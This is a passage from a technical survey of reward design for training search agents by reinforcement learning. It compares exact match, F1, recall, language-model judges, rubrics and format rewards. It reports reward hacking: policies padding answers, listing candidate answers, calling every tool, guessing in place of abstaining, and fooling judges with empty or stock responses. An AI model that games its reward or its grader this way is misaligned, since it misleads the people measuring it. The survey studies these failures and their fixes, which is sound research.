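More generally, suppose the likelier answer has probability $p$ and the other has probability $q$. Under F1, naming only the likelier answer earns $p$ on average, and naming both earns $\tfrac{2}{3}(p+q)$. Naming both therefore earns more when $q$ is more than half of $p$. If there are only two candidates, this happens when the model is less than two-thirds sure of its first choice.

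F1 limits the gain from listing several candidate answers. With $k$ equally likely one-word candidates, naming one earns $1/k$ on average and naming all of them earns $2/(k+1)$, which is always less than twice as much. Under recall, naming all of them earns 1 regardless of $k$. Extra words reduce F1 further. "Paris or Lyon" has three words, so it earns 0.5, the same as the average for naming one of the two cities.

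A model can also hedge by leaving out a detail. Suppose it can reliably give the month and year of the composer's birth, but not the day. "June 1943" has an F1 of 0.8 against the reference "2 June 1943". A full date scores 1 if the day is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so including the day raises the expected F1 only if the day has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under exact match, "June 1943" scores 0, so the model should always guess a day.

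Models do learn to exploit recall rewards. When *MaskSearch* (2025) used word recall as the reward, the policy padded its answers with irrelevant text. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports similar behavior in chemistry, where a 7B model learned which software tools to call. A reward based only on recall led the model to call every tool, and its calls scored an F1 of 32.82 out of 100. With a precision term in the reward, the F1 was 95.38.

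Substring match has the same loophole. In *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), training on it often produced long answers that contained the right one among irrelevant information. Sun and colleagues describe the same behaviour in early tests of what they call an exact-match reward, so they chose F1 for *ZeroSearch*. They were probably using substring match in those tests, since a single extra word would have reduced an exact-match score, as defined above, to 0.

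Exact match removes any reason to pad an answer or list alternatives, because the best strategy is to give the single most probable string. It still rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score 0, so any guess with some chance of matching is better than abstaining. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests this on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted from the corpus. Within 100 steps of Search-R1 training, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed. F1 creates the same incentive, because it also gives 0 for abstaining and never goes below 0.

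### Why partial credit might help anyway

The main argument for F1 is that the model can still learn when no answer is fully correct. *TeaRAG* (2025), which trains agents to search with fewer tokens, uses F1 because exact-match rewards were too sparse to distinguish between answers. GRPO, for example, learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so exact match provides no signal when every answer in the group is wrong, while F1 can still reward some of them more than others.

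Take five rollouts for the question about the composer. None gives the full correct date, so exact match scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. F1 separates them:

| Final answer | EM | F1 | Advantage under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| June 3, 1943 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1943 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| May 1950 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

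Training on this group makes the rollouts that found the right year more likely. This is useful if those rollouts also searched better, which is plausible for dates. It is less plausible for names, because sharing a surname with the right person is weak evidence of a good search. A drawback of partial credit is that the largest advantage in this example goes to an answer that omits the day.

The benefit of F1 over exact match depends on how often the model is right. If each rollout has a 5% chance of an exact match, most groups of five contain no success, but at 40% only about 9% of groups would be all correct or all wrong. F1 should therefore help most when a weak model trains on hard questions. It should also matter less with PPO, which can give a wrong answer a negative advantage even if no better answer to the same question was sampled.

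### The first comparison, at 7 billion parameters

Song and colleagues compared answer rewards by training the 7B Qwen2.5 base model with Reinforce++, a variant of REINFORCE. They used 16 rollouts for each of 8,148 medium and difficult questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had needed at least ten attempts to get each of these questions right. The table gives the substring match percentages on the test questions.

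| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Substring match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The F1 reward beat the exact-match reward by 21 points on average, but only by about three on HotpotQA. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, but the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA look more like a failure to learn to answer the questions than a problem with phrasing. The model trained on exact match scored 29.0 on exact match, 29.0 on substring match and 30.0 on F1, so nearly all its failures had almost no words in common with the reference. If it had often given the right answer in different words, the more lenient substring and F1 scores would have been higher.

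The rewards also differed in scale, with exact match and substring match giving +1 for success and −1 for failure, while F1 ran from 0 to 1. The recipe also subtracts 2 for a format error, which equals the gap between a right and a wrong answer under exact match or substring match but is twice that gap under F1. The ablation appears to rest on one run per reward. It is reasonable evidence that F1 can work well at this size, but weak evidence that exact match has to do so much worse.

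### A comparison in which F1 did worse

Xu and colleagues found the opposite in the standard Search-R1 setting. They trained 7B and 3B models with PPO for 600 steps on NQ and HotpotQA, using the prompt that does not ask for written reasoning. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks, scored by both metrics. F1+ is their modified F1 reward.

| Training reward | 7B, EM score | 7B, F1 score | 3B, EM score | 3B, F1 score |
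|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The 7B model trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, even when F1 was the metric. At 3B, the two scored almost the same. Xu and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, and their table has one result for each reward and model size. The gap of 0.031 at 7B is only slightly larger than the differences between independent reproductions of Search-R1.

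Over the first 250 steps, answers were a little longer under F1 than under exact match, with a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42 and a 90th percentile of 4 against 3. This fits the hedging calculation, but the extra length could equally come from titles and fuller names. The main problem was that the F1 runs became unstable later in training.

### Answer avoidance

When the score fell sharply in those runs, so did the share of rollouts that contained an answer, while accuracy among the rollouts that did answer stayed roughly constant. The score fell because the model was answering less and less often, which Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. They saw the same pattern with a 3B model.

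Their explanation is that a missing answer earns the same 0 as a wrong one, so the policy drifts towards the simpler behaviour of not answering. This tie in scores does not explain why training with F1 in particular collapsed. Exact match has the same tie, and there it also covers partly correct answers, which score 0. If the tie were enough to cause collapse, training with exact match should be at least as vulnerable.

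Under either reward, giving no answer is never better than answering. An answer earns at least 0 and sometimes more, so a policy that maximised its expected reward would always answer. PPO should also discourage a missing answer whenever the critic predicts a positive reward, because the advantage is then negative.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a related collapse, in which a model learns to decline every question. In that analysis, the collapse can occur only if answering every question loses score on average, which can happen when wrong answers earn a negative reward. Wrong answers earn 0 in Xu and colleagues' F1 runs, so the condition does not hold and the theory does not explain their result.

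Another of their examples suggests that the cause is not specific to F1. A model trained with exact match and the prompt that asks for written reasoning was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It searched and found a passage that gave 1941, then wrote 1941 inside one pair of reasoning tags after another and never put it in an answer tag. The reference was 1939, so the answer would have scored 0 anyway. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance too, although it looks more like a loop than a decision to withhold a doubtful answer.

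F1+ breaks the tie directly:

$$R_{F1+}=R_{F1}-0.1\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{no search}]-0.1\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{no answer}]$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that has searched now gets 0 for a completely wrong answer and −0.1 for giving no answer. With this change, the refusals disappeared and training became stable. The 3B model beat the exact-match version on all seven benchmarks. The 7B model did better than its exact-match version on five benchmarks and worse on PopQA and Bamboogle, with an average gain in exact match of only 0.007.

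This shows that the penalties improved the results with F1 in this setting, but not that F1 is a better answer score than exact match. F1+ adds two penalties at once, so the effect of requiring an answer can't be separated from the effect of requiring a search. The comparison also doesn't include exact match with the same penalties, which might have improved by as much.

### Three reward shapes on a small model

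The comparison by Jayadas and colleagues has the clearest design of the three. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B by GRPO on MuSiQue alone and varied only the reward, which was exact match, F1, or F1 with the 0.1 floor for well-formed wrong answers. They ran each reward with three random seeds, and runs with the same seed used the training data in the same order. The table gives exact match averaged over the seven benchmarks, for the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps of each run.

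| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The exact-match reward came last at every seed. It also had the lowest mean when answers were scored by F1 or substring match, so the choice of metric does not explain the ranking. The untrained model scored 0.092, and the best run, trained with plain F1, reached 0.352 after 310 steps.

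If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds with probability $(1/3)^3$, or about 0.037. This is the most favourable way to count, since the probability that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates all the results. They consider only the gap at seed 44, 0.069 between plain F1 and exact match, clearly larger than this inflation.

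Training length also matters. The exact-match run at seed 44 went on to reach 0.318 by step 310, ahead of the 0.309 for F1 with the floor. Exact match may just be slower to start, in which case a longer experiment could narrow or close the gap.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match left too many groups in which all the rewards were equal. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not test this directly. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients at every seed, as they would expect, and none of the nine runs diverged, which suggests a weak training signal rather than instability.

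On the multi-hop benchmarks, the models trained on exact match also failed to complete 22.8% of their rollouts, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among completed rollouts with two searches, exact match had the highest accuracy, at 0.386 against 0.378 and 0.341. Each model failed to finish different questions, so these accuracies cover different sets of questions. Still, they suggest that the models trained on exact match scored lower overall mainly because they more often failed to answer.

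Partial credit could produce this difference. At the start of training, nearly three-quarters of rollouts ended without a valid answer, usually because they hit the 8,192-token limit. The average reward was then 0.072 under F1 and 0.045 under exact match. Since a missing answer scores 0 under both, rollouts with a valid answer earned about 60% more on average under F1. By the end of the runs at seed 44, the share without a valid answer had fallen to 1% with F1 but only to 37% with exact match.

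### What might reconcile the results

In both later studies, models trained with the worse-performing reward failed to answer more often. That reward was F1 in the study by Xu and colleagues and exact match in the one by Jayadas and colleagues. The setups differ in many ways that could affect the results.

| | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7B | 7B and 3B | 0.8B |
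| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Format term alongside F1 | −2 for errors | None | None, or a 0.1 floor |
| Seeds per reward | Apparently one | Not stated | Three |
| Better of F1 and EM | F1 | EM | F1 |

Differences in the models' initial success rates probably explain part of the disagreement. Exact matches were rare for the 0.8B model on MuSiQue, and Song and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. Xu and colleagues trained larger models partly on single-hop questions, where exact matches are common, and their algorithm, PPO, does not need unequal rewards within a group. Partial credit therefore had less to add. This would explain a smaller benefit from F1, but not a collapse.

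The format term explains another part. Song and colleagues require an answer in the correct tags, so a rollout without one loses 2 points, which strongly discourages answer avoidance. But Jayadas and colleagues use a plain F1 reward with no such penalty, and their models still learned to answer almost every time. They conclude that neither model size nor a format term predicts the collapse.

Training length is a less obvious candidate. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of training as stable, which is 128,000 rollouts at 512 per step. The longest runs of Jayadas and colleagues used about 100,000 rollouts, and Song and colleagues used about 130,000, so both experiments may have ended before a similar collapse could develop. An F1-only run by Verma loosely fits this explanation, since it collapsed and he stopped it at around step 600. The model in that run made tool calls repeatedly,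 but a rollout that uses its whole budget on searches also ends without an answer. Rollout counts are only roughly comparable across models and algorithms, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

How a team picks a checkpoint can also hide instability. One of Jayadas and colleagues' plain F1 runs had a deep drop in held-out accuracy between steps 130 and 190 but later recovered. The drop hardly affects the reported results because they use the best checkpoint. A shared definition of collapse would make such runs easier to compare. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which trains search agents by GRPO with an F1 reward, counts a run as collapsed if its reward reaches 98% of its peak and later stays below 80% of the peak for five steps in a row. It scores collapsed runs at the last checkpoint saved before that point.

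The cause of answer avoidance is still unknown. Finding it would require training with exact match and F1, each with and without the same penalty for a missing answer, using several seeds and continuing well past the first few hundred steps while recording the answer rate. Current evidence favours F1 for weak models on hard questions, provided developers monitor the answer rate or penalise missing answers. For models of 3B and above that already answer many training questions correctly, the evidence does not clearly favour either reward.

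## Rewards given by a model that judges the answer

String scores reject some correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and they suit long reports even less. If a 500-word report contains both words of a two-word reference, its F1 is 4/502, or about 0.008, and its word recall is 1, however good or bad the rest of the report is. Some developers therefore use a language model to judge the answer instead.

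### What the judge reads and returns

The simplest kind of judge compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. Its prompt contains the question and both answers. It outputs "correct" or "incorrect", which the program converts to a reward of 1 or 0. Because the reference is supplied, the judge only has to check whether two short texts mean the same thing, which is much easier than searching for the answer.

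The wording of the judge's prompt determines which answers are rewarded. *MaskSearch* uses a prompt with worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. In these examples, "Malia and Sasha" counts as correct, with or without an admission of doubt, but a list that mixes the right names with wrong ones counts as incorrect. In *PokeeResearch*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B search agent with a similar judge. The 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, includes a judge prompt under which any uncertain answer counts as incorrect.

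In the earlier example of a model choosing between Paris and Lyon, listing both cities earns 0 under either prompt, so the judge removes the incentive to list both that recall creates. Naming one city while admitting doubt earns 0.5 on average under the *MaskSearch* prompt but 0 under the other, so the other prompt trains the model to state its guesses as facts. "I don't know" normally earns 0 under both prompts, as it does under exact match, so the model still gets more reward on average by guessing.

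A judge of this kind also makes mistakes when the reference is faulty. Wan and colleagues found a question about where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot. The reference lists only Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok, so a judge that follows the reference would reject a correct answer. They used a language model to screen their training questions for such problems, and discarded 62% of the original set and 39% of a harder one. The screening rejected any question whose references omitted a valid answer, so many of the discarded references were probably incomplete rather than wrong.

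A judge can also score an answer without a reference answer, using only the question and the answer. It then relies on what it learned in training, which is least reliable on the questions that call for a search. Long reports have no single reference answer, so a developer can instead supply a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) used rubrics to train an 8B model that writes research reports with citations. The table lists the rewards that the three teams describe.

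| System | Judge model | What the judge compares the answer with | Verdict | Other reward terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskSearch | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | A reference | 0 or 1 | Format, half of the total |
| PokeeResearch | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A reference | 0 or 1 | Small format reward |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1-mini | A rubric | 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion | Format, search and citation rewards |

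The abstract of *PokeeResearch* describes rewards for factual accuracy, faithful citation and following instructions. Its method section describes a narrower reward, based on a judgment of whether the answer matches the reference, plus a small bonus for format.

### Recall, a length penalty and a judge in MaskSearch

The *MaskSearch* team tried three answer rewards on a 7B Qwen model. Because word recall had led to padded answers, they next subtracted a penalty for length. For an answer of length $|a|$ and a reference of length $|a^*|$, the reward became

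$$R=\text{recall}-0.2\cdot\min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{|a|}{8\,|a^*|},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

An answer up to eight times as long as the reference receives no length penalty. Beyond that, each doubling of the length adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. The penalty shortened the answers substantially, but the policy then listed candidate answers within the permitted length.

This is easy to predict from the formula. When the reference has two words, the model can write 16 words without penalty, enough for eight two-word names. If eight candidates are equally likely, listing them all earns 1, while naming one earns 0.125 on average. Even a very long answer earns 0.2 if it contains the reference, more than a short wrong answer.

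Removing the free allowance would not have been enough to discourage listing two names. An answer with two names of equal length would then lose 0.2 and earn 0.8, while naming one would earn 0.5 on average. The penalty per doubling of length would have to exceed 0.5 for listing both to earn less than naming one. A penalty that strict would also punish correct answers that are longer than the reference, such as a full name where the reference gives only a surname.

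The third reward was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's judgment of the answer. On the development set, the model trained with this reward scored 34.71 points above the recall version and 19.48 points above the version with the length penalty. These gaps imply that the penalty alone added about 15 points. The paper plots answer lengths without giving values, so the size of the reduction is less clear than its direction.

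The main weakness of this comparison is that a 72B Qwen judge also produced the evaluation scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also score well. The 7B model trained with the judge reward in both stages averaged 71.01% word recall over six benchmarks, which it could not have reached with empty or generic answers. High recall could still come from padded answers or lists, but the judge's prompt tells it to reject lists that contain wrong names.

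### From a rule-based reward to a judge

Wan and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to a 7B base agent, replacing its rule-based answer reward with a judge. They also selected better training questions, let the agent recover from malformed tool calls at test time, and replaced GRPO with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. The average over ten benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 71.07%.

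That gain comes from all four changes. Adding recovery from errors raised the average by 1.2 points from 69.86%, and the judge, RLOO and the new questions together account for the other 8.5 points. The paper shows the judge's separate contribution only as a learning curve, which is better evidence for the direction of the judge's effect than for its size.

A system's score from a judge is not comparable with another system's exact match. When Wan and colleagues had a judge grade a 7B Search-R1 model's answers, the model averaged 74.0% on the seven standard benchmarks, compared with the 43.1% exact match that Jin and colleagues reported. The difference can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the later test also used live Google search and a cleaned set of questions.

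### Rubrics for long reports

In *DR Tulu*, each question $x$ has a set of criteria $r_k$ with weights $w_k$. The judge scores the report $y$ as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each one, and the reward is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\operatorname{Judge}(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose a report fully meets a criterion of weight 2 and half meets one of weight 1, but also has a fault of weight −1. Its reward is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. The divisor is the sum of the positive weights, so a report that meets every criterion and has no faults scores 1. A report scores below 0 if its faults outweigh the criteria it meets.

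Writing the criteria is the difficult part. Shao and colleagues run a search on each question and give the results to GPT-4.1, which writes an initial rubric used throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the group of rollouts sampled for a question, including the text they retrieved, and writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful facts that only some of the rollouts found. Negative criteria penalize bad behavior, such as copying retrieved passages word for word, which makes citations look precise.

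To limit the amount of judging, the program removes new criteria on which every rollout in the group scored the same, then keeps those whose scores vary most. With GRPO's standard normalisation, removing the uniform criteria doesn't affect the current update, because it only shifts and rescales the group's rewards, but it could affect later ones. Once no rollout shows a bad habit, the program removes the criterion against it, so the habit could return unpunished until GPT-4.1 wrote a new criterion.

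Shao and colleagues tested three kinds of fixed rubric by training for 500 steps from the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
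| Rubrics written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The general rubric, a single prompt that scores any report, is similar to a judge without a reference. It produced no gain on average and lowered three of the four scores. Search-based rubrics did best, but almost all of their gain came on ScholarQA, a benchmark of scientific literature reviews. All the training questions in this test were scientific, which probably explains much of why the gain was concentrated there.

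In a longer comparison, adding criteria during training raised scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. In the full recipe, reinforcement learning raised the average over the four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. All four benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they do not simply repeat the training reward. However, a model that had learned to score well with rubric judges in general might still score higher on these benchmarks.

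Shao and colleagues used only long-form questions for reinforcement learning, but average accuracy on three short-answer benchmarks also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%. This is partial evidence that the model learned more than how to write impressive reports. However, a higher reward during training did not reliably predict higher benchmark scores, so the rubric score is an imperfect guide to progress.

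In the same tests, the 7B Search-R1 model averaged only 14.9 on the long-form benchmarks. This is weak evidence against string rewards, because the model was never trained on reports and its lack of citations lowered its ScholarQA score. But it shows that success on short answers does not automatically carry over to reports.

### The cost of a verdict

A judge has to process a prompt for every rollout, unlike a string comparison. *PokeeResearch* samples eight rollouts for each of 64 questions at every step, so its 140 training steps need 71,680 verdicts. A rubric multiplies this count by the number of criteria if the judge scores each one separately.

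The computation a model needs per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a 72B judge needs about ten times as much per token as a 7B policy. A 500-token judge prompt would then take about as much computation as 5,000 tokens of the policy's text. Responses in Wan and colleagues' experiments were between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, so grading a short answer with a large judge can take about as much computation as producing it. The judge takes less time, however, because it reads its prompt in parallel.

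Cheaper judges seem adequate on ordinary answers. Wan and colleagues trained one agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and another with GPT-5 Nano, and the two learned about equally well. In *DR Tulu*, replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model training started from, reduced the average score after 1,000 steps from 59.6 to 58.3. The fine-tuned model had scored 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so most of the gain does not depend on a stronger judge. Qwen3-8B also had less information than the GPT models, because it wrote new criteria from the final answers rather than whole rollouts.

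A program can save more calls by checking for an exact match first and calling the judge only when the strings differ. In the evaluation of 171,228 answers described earlier, this would have given the same verdicts for less money.

### How often judges are wrong

Wan and colleagues compared Flash Lite's verdicts with those of the larger Gemini Flash on 1,176 answers. The two agreed on 1,148 (97.62%). The team read the other 28 and found that Flash Lite was wrong in 15 and Flash in 13. Four of these errors were false positives, where the judge accepted a wrong answer, and 24 were false negatives, where it rejected a correct one.

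These counts are lower bounds because the team did not read the answers on which both models agreed, and two models from the same family may well share mistakes. The larger model was meant to stand in for human judgment, but it was wrong almost as often as the smaller one in the cases the team checked.

Errors that are unrelated to what the policy writes do limited harm. If the judge accepts wrong answers with probability $f$ and rejects right ones with probability $n$, a policy that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

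$$f+(1-f-n)\,p$$

As long as the judge's false positive rate $f$ and false negative rate $n$ add up to less than 1, a more accurate policy earns a higher average reward. The errors mainly add noise, and false positives add the most when correct answers are rare. With $f=0.02$ and no false negatives, about 28% of positive verdicts go to wrong answers when the policy is right 5% of the time, compared with about 3% when it is right 40% of the time.

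The danger comes when $f$ depends on something the policy controls. If the judge accepts one style of wrong answer more often than others, training will make that style more common, and an error rate measured on ordinary answers will no longer apply.

### Empty and generic answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned to exploit its judge during training. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which *MaskSearch* also used, compared each response with a reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge consistently accepted them even though they consisted of stock openings that announce a solution without giving one.

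The team then tested this weakness by giving a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and generic opening phrases, on five sets of questions with reference answers. Three of the sets were mathematical. The closest to a search agent's task was a mixed set that included factual and commonsense questions. The table gives the percentage of these empty responses that each judge accepted, and the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree.

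| Judge | Mixed set, average | All five sets, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.2 | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4 | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 | Not reported |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 37.3 | Not reported |

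Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched human judgments of ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted two-thirds of answers with no substance. A policy that answers 40% of questions correctly would therefore earn more reward from this judge by giving such answers. High agreement with people on ordinary answers is poor evidence that a judge is safe to use as a source of reward.

Zhao and colleagues did not test search agents or any Gemini model, so these results do not show that judges of search agents are equally easy to fool. In *MaskSearch*, the same 72B judge apparently did not cause a collapse. Its prompt may have helped, because it marks as incorrect an example answer that discusses the question without giving the names. The policy may also have produced empty answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

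### Making a judge harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train a judge on examples of the problem. They took 160,000 graded responses from earlier work, added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, and labelled each added sentence incorrect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on both sets. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, while the 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. The added examples contained none of the ten test responses, so the judges had not simply memorised them.

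The 7B judge did not lose accuracy on ordinary answers. Its agreement with people was 0.90, up from 0.80 for the original model. On VerifyBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult grading cases, it was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 76.0% for a rule-based checker.

An earlier 7B judge, trained only on the original 160,000 examples, had already achieved most of this improvement, however. It accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average and 11.5% in the worst case, so the new examples mainly reduced the remaining failures. Those failures matter because a policy in training will tend to find the phrase that the judge accepts most often.

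Some simpler remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger judges were not consistently safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good agreement and relatively few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty responses.

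Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge compares only the response and the reference, worked much better in most cases. For Qwen2.5-72B, acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the mixed set, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. Search agents give short answers that a judge can often, but not always, compare with the reference without seeing the question. For example, whether "Boycott" matches "their nations boycotted games" depends on the question.

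A program could also reject blank answers and known stock phrases before calling the judge. This would stop the simplest cases, but a fixed list would miss others. Zhao and colleagues looked for phrases with similar meanings and found one that GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of the arithmetic questions. It is safer to send empty and generic answers to the judge throughout training, and to have a different judge or a person grade a sample of the policy's answers.

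## Rewards for correct format

A search agent has to write its queries and answer in a fixed format, and string scores and judges can only grade an answer that the program can extract. Many developers therefore add a format reward for using the required tags or tool calls.

Format errors do more damage to a search agent than to a model solving mathematics problems. If a model solves an equation but forgets the tags around the result, a more tolerant program could still recover the number. In a search agent, the program only sends a query that it finds between search tags, so a malformed query never reaches the search engine and the model has to continue without the evidence. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call correct format crucial because the closing search tag passes control of the rollout to the search engine.

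*Maestro* (2026) trains a 4B model to call other models and tools. Without a format reward, the model often wrote a search and an answer in the same step, where the rules allow only one. The calls failed, and the system mostly fell back on the 4B model's direct answers. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy more than removing the outcome reward did, because a model trained on format alone could still use the tools. In *MetaForge* (2026), which trains agents to find and build tools, the format reward also mattered more than the other two auxiliary rewards.

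An outcome reward already discourages format errors indirectly. A rollout without a readable answer scores 0, and one whose query failed is less likely to be right. But this signal is weak early in training, when nearly every rollout scores 0 anyway. A format reward is meant to provide a stronger signal at that stage.

### What counts as well formed

Format checks differ a lot in strictness. *MaskSearch* uses string matching to check whether the response contains the markers that separate its stages. Chen and colleagues check the tags and require a box around the final answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives partial credit: 0.5 for answer tags, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for reasoning and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call.

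In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues use a stricter checker. It requires equal numbers of opening and closing tags of each type, then checks the rollout in order. The model must reason first, and may then search or answer. After each set of retrieved passages, it must reason again. The rollout must end with an answer, and even one stray word between two tagged parts makes it fail. A rollout in which the model reasons and then answers without searching still passes. *StepSearch* (2025) rules this out by requiring at least one round of reasoning and searching.

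An all-or-nothing format check becomes harder to pass as rollouts get longer. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, checks the syntax, required fields and argument types of every tool call, and treats format as a hard constraint on the whole rollout. If each call is valid with probability 0.99, a rollout with four calls passes 96% of the time, but one with 50 calls passes only 61%. Such a rule also discourages the model from searching unless the error rate is very low.

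### Four ways to add format to the reward

The simplest method gives format a fixed share of the total:

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{format}}$$

*MaskSearch* sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, so format counts as much as the answer. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trains multimodal models to search, uses the same form but reduces the answer score when the model has searched. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) also trains a multimodal search agent and gives separate weights to the tags around the answer and the syntax of the tool calls.

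Chen and colleagues use a floor, which applies only when the answer shares no words with the reference:

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1 & \text{if } F_1>0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1=0 \text{ and the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*DeepResearcher* (2025) subtracts for errors instead of paying for correct format:

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1 & \text{if the format is correct}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

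Jin and colleagues set a reward for each of four cases, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer, correct format}\\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, incorrect format}\\ \lambda & \text{wrong answer, correct format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, incorrect format}\end{cases}$$

The table compares the four rules, counting an answer as right if it earns the full answer score and wrong if it earns none.

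| Rollout | MaskSearch | Floor of 0.1 | Penalty of −1 | Four cases, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, malformed | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, well formed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The entry of 1 for a right but malformed rollout under the floor assumes that the program can still read the answer.

When the answer score is 0 or 1, the four-case rule is the same as the fixed share with $\alpha=\lambda$. A format penalty can also be rewritten as a share by shifting and rescaling the reward, which makes no difference with GRPO. Song and colleagues subtract 2 from the F1 score for a format error. Adding 2 to the result and dividing by 3 gives one-third of the F1 score plus two-thirds for correct format, so their rule gives format more weight than *MaskSearch* does. The rule in *DeepResearcher* similarly matches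 a share of one-half, except that it gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format.

### Twelve comparisons with and without a format term

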